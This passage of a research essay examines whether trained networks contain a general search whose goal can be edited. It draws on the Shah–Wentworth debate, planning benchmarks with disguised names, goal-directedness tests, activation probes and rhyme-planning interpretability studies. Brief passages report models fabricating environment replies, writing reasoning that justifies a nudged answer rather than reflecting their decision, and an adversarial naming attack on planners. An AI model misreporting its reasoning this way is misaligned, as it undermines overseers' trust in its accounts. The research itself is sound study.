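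Shah and Wentworth had different systems in mind. Shah meant one big search for a single goal, and asked why training wouldn't build heuristics for that goal into it. Wentworth meant a search that the rest of the system calls with one subgoal after another, so it can't be tied to any one of them. Shah then asked about the part that chooses the subgoals. If someone can replace that part with a fixed goal and the system still works well, why wouldn't training have put "reward" there already?

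Wentworth replied that only the outermost call needs to change. To send the planner to Denver, an editor would replace "Seattle" in the first call and let the search keep calling itself with cities along the way as goals. If the editor replaced the goal in every call, the search would return directions to Denver even when the planner needed a route to Salt Lake City. Shah accepted that a network could learn such a design and saw no strong reason why retargeting it would fail, but still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing a minor role.

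One difficulty with Wentworth's answer is that, in a system trained on one goal, only the outermost call receives the same goal every time. Training could replace that call with a stored habit of setting off for Seattle and keep the general search for the shorter trips. Someone editing the system might then be able to redirect any leg of the journey but find no overall goal of Seattle to overwrite. The language-model edit by Sen Sharma and colleagues in 2026 also changed a sub-goal, so it doesn't settle whether the outermost goal is as easy to change.

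### Where the heuristics come from

Shah mainly objected that a network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then the result depends mostly on proposing good ones, and changing the standard for comparing them may achieve little. Suppose a network proposes plans using habits formed for the old goal, and 1% of those plans happen to suit the new one. With ten proposals, the chance that at least one is suitable is about 10%. With 500 it is over 99%. But if only one in a million is suitable, even a million proposals give a chance of just 63%.

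Wentworth objected that most of a search's work can go into breaking a big problem into small ones. A plan with 20 decisions and ten options for each has 10²⁰ versions. If the plan splits into ten separate problems of two decisions each, there are only 1,000 combinations to check. This reduction depends on the smaller problems having little effect on each other.

Even so, an efficient search needs heuristics, and Shah expected these to be very specific to the goal. Wentworth's fourth reason is that they depend more on the environment, and that a planner can also generate them as needed. The best-understood way to do so is problem relaxation:

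1. Ignore some of the problem's constraints.
2. Solve the easier problem that remains.
3. Use that solution to decide where to search first in the full problem.

In a grid maze, the planner can estimate the distance to a goal by ignoring the walls. The shortest route from square (1, 1) to square (4, 5) would then take 3 + 4 = 7 steps. The real route may take 15, but it can't take fewer than 7, because every route through the maze would also be allowed without the walls. The estimate is therefore never too high, as A* requires. If the goal moves to (6, 1), the same calculation gives 5.

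Relaxation can also handle a new kind of goal. Suppose the owner wants the agent to end up at least five squares from a lamp, measured as if there were no walls. An agent two squares away needs at least three more steps, so the estimate is 3. A network that had learned only to reduce its distance to a target would have no useful heuristic for this goal. Nathan Helm-Burger suggested, in a comment on Wentworth's post, testing whether an agent can generate new heuristics or just reuses a few, and a goal like this one would suit that test.

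Other heuristics are useful for many goals and don't have to be generated again for each one. If two rooms share a single door, "head for the door" helps with every trip between them. In Wentworth's example, someone with a full calendar plans a grocery trip by first finding a free slot, then picking a shop near where they will be before or after it. The same method works for a film or a workout. Time, money and travel speed limit most plans, whatever their goal.

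This is plausible for errands, but the failed transfers between Hex and Misère Hex suggest that it does not hold for every pair of goals. Whether a position is good in those games depends almost entirely on whether the player wants to connect the two sides. Relaxation also has limits, as with the goal behind a wall. Shah thought A* would need heuristics far more specialized than today's to become really powerful.

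### Stockfish and the pawns

Another commenter argued that the best program for one goal, given a fixed amount of compute, can almost never be retargetable. The example was Stockfish given the goal of maximizing the number of pawns it ever has. Since a player starts with eight pawns and can never gain more, this goal is trivial unless it means keeping as many as possible. Stockfish could still look ahead through the moves. But its evaluation estimates who is likely to win, so finding equally good heuristics for keeping pawns would take a separate learning process. Its endgame tables, which list the outcomes of positions with few pieces left, would probably have to be recomputed too.

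The commenter expected specialized heuristics to make a program many times faster, and compared random sorting with quicksort, a standard sorting method. Shuffling ten cards until they happen to be in order takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, while quicksort needs about 25 comparisons. But the example also supports Wentworth's view, because quicksort will sort cards by number, by colour or in reverse if someone changes the rule for comparing two of them. It is specialized for sorting but not for any one order, so a method can gain a lot of speed from the structure of its task and still serve many goals within it.

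Chess programs offer a partial check. Fairy-Stockfish, which is derived from Stockfish, plays many regional, historical and modern chess variants, as well as games with user-defined rules. Its developers report very high playing strength in almost all the variants it supports, so Stockfish's search can serve many games. But people adapted Stockfish to these games, so this success doesn't show that a network trained only to win at chess would contain a search separable from its evaluation.

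One reply to the Stockfish argument was that people worry about general AI, not specialized programs like these, and that a general system must by definition handle many goals. The commenter answered that it may handle some much worse than others. People are general too, yet they are better at climbing mountains than at playing Go, and better at seeking status than at making large cubes of iron. Likewise, a general AI might have excellent heuristics for goals it trained on, such as making computer chips, but poor ones for human values, which are hard to measure and so hard to train on.

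Someone else replied to the commenter that a retargeted system could still pursue human values well enough if it faced little competition. The commenter thought even moderate competition would matter, because the gap would be more like the gap between modern deep learning and earlier methods than a tenfold difference in efficiency. Both assume that the system accepts the new goal, but they disagree about how competently it would pursue it, so a test that records only whether the system tries to reach the goal can't settle their disagreement.

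### Are people retargetable?

Shah expected that someone who could read and edit a human brain in detail still couldn't easily retarget its search. Wentworth expected that they basically could, and gave the example of Benito, who works on the web forum LessWrong. Over a couple of years, Benito had to find housing for 13 people with two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and settle neighbours' complaints about a party. Most of these jobs came up only once, and Wentworth thought Benito did them decently.

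Wentworth also conceded that most people rely on stored habits most of the time, and that a person rewired to pursue a single target would be very unlike a normal human.

Benito's job is good evidence that people can plan for many subgoals, but weaker evidence that their outermost goal can be replaced. Benito received the tasks in ordinary language, which is input retargeting, and presumably took them on for much the same reasons each time, such as wanting to do the job well. Nothing in the example replaced those reasons. The proposal to retarget the search requires something closer to giving a person a new purpose in life, which may be very hard even if that person will plan almost anything for an employer.

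### What each argument predicts

The arguments lead to different expectations for a retargeting experiment:

| Argument | What it needs | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Compact solutions | No short rule solves the tasks, and compute is plentiful | Search appears once the tasks outgrow what the network can store |
| Varied tasks | Training tasks differ in their goals | Success on held-out goals rises with the number of training goals, even with the same layouts |
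| Recursion | The network can reuse one part many times | Edits to subgoals work even after training on one final goal |
| Shared heuristics | The same few constraints limit most goals | New goals need little extra compute, except where they reverse what counts as a good position |
| Proposals do most of the work (Shah) | The network proposes plans from stored habits | New goals fail with few proposals, and succeed with many or with a retrained proposer |
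| Specialization (Stockfish) | Compute is tight, and training rewards one goal | The system pursues the new goal, but far less well than one trained for it |

The existing evidence doesn't show which argument is right. In Anand and colleagues' tests, MuZero did worse on new tasks when it had trained on more tasks. This is limited evidence against the argument from varied tasks, because MuZero also did worse on the training tasks, and its search was built in, so the result concerns how well a search generalizes and not whether one develops. In 2024, *Searching for Searching for Search* called it an open question whether leading models were closer to search or to a collection of heuristics, and judged that they weren't searching particularly well.

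A more direct experiment would train identical networks on the same mazes, for the same amount of training, with one, ten or a hundred kinds of goal. It would then test each network on held-out goals, including some that reverse a training goal, and vary how long the network can compute before it moves. If training on more goals improved the scores but extra computing time made no difference, the networks would probably have learned a broad set of reflexes. If extra time helped most on the held-out goals, that would be much better evidence for the kind of search Wentworth expects.

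## Testing language-model agents

A language model passes the simplest retargeting test because a new prompt can give it a new goal without changing its weights. For example, the same model can plan a menu and then a train journey. But it may plan well only for goals that resemble those in its training text. It may also use a separate mechanism for each kind of goal, like the corridor agent with its stored lists, or have no internal goal that an experimenter could edit instead of changing the prompt.

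### Familiar problems with unfamiliar names

It is hard to know which goals are held out for a model trained on much of the internet. One remedy is to disguise a familiar problem by replacing every name in it with a random string. Planning programs usually receive a problem as a list of objects, facts and actions, with rules for when each action is allowed and what it changes. Renaming leaves those rules intact, so it doesn't affect a conventional planner, which never uses the meanings of the names. A model that relied on training text about stacking blocks should do worse.

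*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 new planning problems of eight types, including block stacking, deliveries and Sokoban. Some of the block-stacking problems had hundreds of blocks. A program checked every plan.

| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
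| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6% of its score when the names were disguised, so most of its skill didn't depend on familiar names. In its written reasoning, it still regularly identified four of the eight types from their structure, for example by inferring that a grid with things to push must be Sokoban. This doesn't seem to explain the high score, because its total fell by 7 both on the four types it recognized (from 104 to 97) and on the four it never did (from 141 to 134).

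Weaker models can depend much more on names. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, on the same 40 block problems with different proportions of the names replaced. It solved 27 with ordinary names, 19 with half replaced and 16 with all replaced. It always attempted a plan, but with names replaced, more of its actions were malformed or broke the rules. Problem relaxation doesn't have this weakness, and an estimate based on it predicted the length of the shortest plan about equally well for ordinary and disguised block problems.

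Random names may not be the hardest either. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a language model to choose misleading names, which could lower planning success by more than 70%.

All these tests change the wording of the goal more than the goal itself. The goal in a disguised block problem is still a certain arrangement of blocks, a kind of goal that models have encountered many times. A harder test would also use an unusual goal, such as reaching the arrangement without ever having more than three towers.

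### Skills that go unused

A model may accept a goal and have the skills for it, yet not use them fully. Everitt and colleagues score this by comparing a model's performance with the best its own skills would allow. They used four block-building tasks that required gathering information, thinking through options, carrying out a plan, or all three.

The eight models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, and the order was similar when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently the models rebuilt a fallen tower. They take this as a sign that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model rather than of the task. Goal-directedness is also distinct from skill, since GPT-4o was almost perfect at building specified towers but did no better than the other models when it also had to work out which towers to build.

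A prompt encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what its measured skills would allow.

Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in early 2025, mostly on models from 2024. Every goal involved towers of blocks, so the stable ranking may not extend to very different goals. They also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often made up the environment's replies, which made them hard to score. The test covers only goals stated in the prompt, but a model may also have learned in training to keep its answers short, a goal that would compete with taking careful measurements.

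### A useless key

A competing goal can lead an agent to take a detour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on navigating grids to a goal square. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time.

The agent's moves got worse as the task got harder. On the smallest grids (7 squares wide), 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% on grids 15 squares wide. It made no mistakes on grids without walls, but only 67% of its moves were optimal in mazes without loops.

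The experimenters then mirrored, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference. This suggests that the agent doesn't depend on one layout, but it may not rule out a hidden preference for one corner, like the maze network's. If the original goals were spread evenly over the grid, such a preference would help on some grids and hurt on others, and the average would be the same before and after a rotation.

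Adding a key was more revealing:

| Grid | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way, and a key opens it | Fetched the key and reached the goal every time |
| There is a key but no door | Reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but picked up the key in 17% of runs |
| Two routes are equally short, and one has a useless key | Picked up the key in 67% of runs |

The perfect score with the door is weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because the agent was told in the prompt that it must get the key before it can open a door. It only had to follow this advice and didn't need to discover the subgoal itself.

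Without a door, 97% of the agent's moves were optimal, and 75% of the rest went towards the key. With two equal routes, taking the key added no moves, and an agent with no preference would have taken it about half the time. So the agent had a modest preference for the key. The experimenters suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the prompt doesn't always override this association. A tester who gives a language model a new goal should therefore include objects that look like goals but aren't.

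The agent did badly when it could see only the squares it had already come near. It retraced its steps and walked into known dead ends. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a much stronger model, had the same problems. The goal hadn't changed, so a tester who used only these grids could have mistaken the agent's poor exploration for a problem with the goal.

### What the probes found in the activations

The experimenters trained probes to read the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activations by classifying each square as agent, goal, wall or empty. On grids 11 squares wide, a linear probe was right 39% of the time and a small neural network 76%, so the model seems to encode the map nonlinearly. The probe often marked several squares as the goal, but its top prediction was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

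Other probes tried to predict the agent's next ten moves. The results changed once the model had written out its reasoning:

| What the probe had to get right | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The contents of a square | 75% | 60% |
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| All of the next five moves | 7.3% | Lower |

After reasoning, the activations seem to contain less information about the map and more about the next step. Random guessing is a weak baseline for predicting five moves because agents often keep going in the same direction. It would get all five right only 0.1% of the time, but if each move repeated the last one 60% of the time, guessing a random direction and sticking with it would be right about 3% of the time. A probe that saw only the grid, like those Bush used in Craftax, would have been a better comparison.

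The experimenters also used the decoded maps to explain the agent's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% would have been optimal on the decoded one, which suggests that the agent often misread the grid rather than ignored its goal. Overall, however, the agent's moves matched the real grid more often (87%) than the decoded one (82.5%). It is also unclear how often an equally imprecise map would make a wrong move look optimal by chance.

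These results come only from decoding. To find out what causes the agent's moves, the experimenters copied activations between runs in which the agent or the goal was in different places. Copying a single layer never changed the move. Copying all the layers at once did, whether at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the answer. In 144 control runs where both grids called for the same move, copying left the move unchanged, so the edits weren't simply disrupting the model.

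This shows that the copied activations matter, but it doesn't isolate a goal. Copying every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model the other grid, and copying every layer just before the answer is close to copying the answer. The experimenters tested only three layers individually, so a smaller edit might still work.

### Replacing a planned rhyme

Researchers have had more success with much shorter-range goals. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet. After a first line about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

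Lindsey and colleagues used a second network to break the model's activations down into features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the second line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The model changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, as one would expect if it was writing towards a chosen ending.

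Researchers could also insert a word that didn't fit, such as "green". Jacopin (2026) notes in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time in a sample of 25 poems. The same edit had no effect at other positions in the text. Few of these poems would have ended in "green" without the edit, so the baseline is close to zero and 70% is a strong result.

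Whether this gives the model a new goal depends on what counts as the goal. If the goal is to finish the couplet with a rhyme, then "rabbit" is part of a plan, and switching to "habit" changes the plan but still achieves the goal. Switching to "green" made the model write towards an ending that doesn't rhyme, which defeats the original goal, at least for that line. But the model may have had little chance to recover, because the edited activations at the line break keep influencing the rest of the line.

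The edit also sets only one word, about a line ahead, and requires a feature for that word. The experimenters found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan its rhymes.

### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tried a simpler edit on 23 open models. They built steering vectors from the difference in activations between first lines with two different rhymes, and added them at a single position. In most models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the unedited model rhymed at all. For example, the edit changed the end of one model's line from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light".

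To check that the edit affected the whole line, they removed the first line and the final word, then asked the model to supply a new final word. The model completed lines written under the edit with the new rhyme almost as often as it completed ordinary lines with their original rhyme. The edit had therefore changed the earlier words to fit the new ending.

In most of the models, though, the edit worked only on the last word of the first line. An edit there may change only the model's record of how that word sounds, much as cooling a thermostat's sensor changes its reading. The goal would still be to rhyme with the first line, but the model would have the wrong sound for that line's ending. A successful edit at the line break is better evidence of a stored plan, and this edit worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

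Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar split with another method. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. But when they replaced those activations with ones from a different couplet, only Gemma-3-27B switched to that couplet's rhyme, in up to 63% of attempts. The effect was close to zero in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, so these two models had the information at the line break but didn't use it there.

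Smaller models seem to plan less. Jacopin tried to repeat the Anthropic result on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Editing features worked only at the last position before the rhyming word, where an edit changes the next word rather than a plan. Follow-up experiments found no effect at the line break. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) report in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights often identify a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom plan far ahead in couplets.

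### One mechanism or several?

Maar and colleagues also asked questions whose answers were nouns, such as "eye" or "heart". Steering a model from one noun to the other also changed the article before it, from "an" to "a". So the same kind of edit can reset two kinds of short-range goal, a rhyme and an answer.

In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carried much of the information about the planned rhyme. In four examples, copying just those two heads' outputs from an edited run reproduced 59% to 93% of the edit's effect. Those heads contributed little when the model answered questions. A different head seemed important for that task. The two mechanisms had a similar structure but used different heads, as one would expect if the model had several task-specific planners rather than one general-purpose search.

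This evidence comes from one fairly small model and two very simple goals, and longer tasks may work differently. The sub-goal that Sen Sharma and colleagues transplanted also worked in a different programming language, so its encoding wasn't tied to one kind of text. Their edit comes closer than any other in these studies to replacing part of a prompt from inside the network, although the model could already carry out the new sub-goal when asked.

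### When the model writes its plan down

When a model writes out its reasoning, it isn't obvious which parts of the planner have to stay the same when the goal changes. The weights stay fixed, but the model also writes a method for the problem, reads it back and follows it. On block problems, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote that it would put every block on the table and then build the towers. This method works for any arrangement of blocks but not for deliveries, so the model has to write a different method for those.

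If only the weights count as machinery, every model that follows prompts keeps its machinery, so this condition excludes none of them. If the written method also counts, the model may be building a new planner for each kind of goal. The weights would then contain a general ability to produce planners, but each planner might serve only a narrow family of goals.

To measure how much a model gains by writing a new method for each goal, a tester could ask it to write a method before it knows the goal, then reveal the goal and let it use only that method. The tester would compare the model's score on this test with its score when it can reason freely.

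A model can also search for a plan in the text it writes. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning for disguised problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. The extra text may have made up for the missing familiar names by letting the model try more options, but the model may also have used much of it to keep track of the strange names. Limiting the length of the reasoning and measuring which goals show the largest drop in performance would help to separate these explanations.

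However, a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it decides. Maar and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. In those cases, the model had settled on the answer before it wrote the argument.

An experimenter can also change the goal in a model's written reasoning. Suppose the model has noted that it must reach the green square, and the experimenter changes "green" to "red" in its notes but leaves the prompt alone. The model might follow its notes, or reread the prompt and correct them. An edit to the model's activations can also change what it writes in its notes. If the edited model writes "I need to reach the red square", it may keep going there after the experimenter removes the edit, because it is now following its own text. To test whether an internal edit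 has a lasting effect, the experimenter should therefore remove the edit and delete whatever the model wrote while the edit was active.
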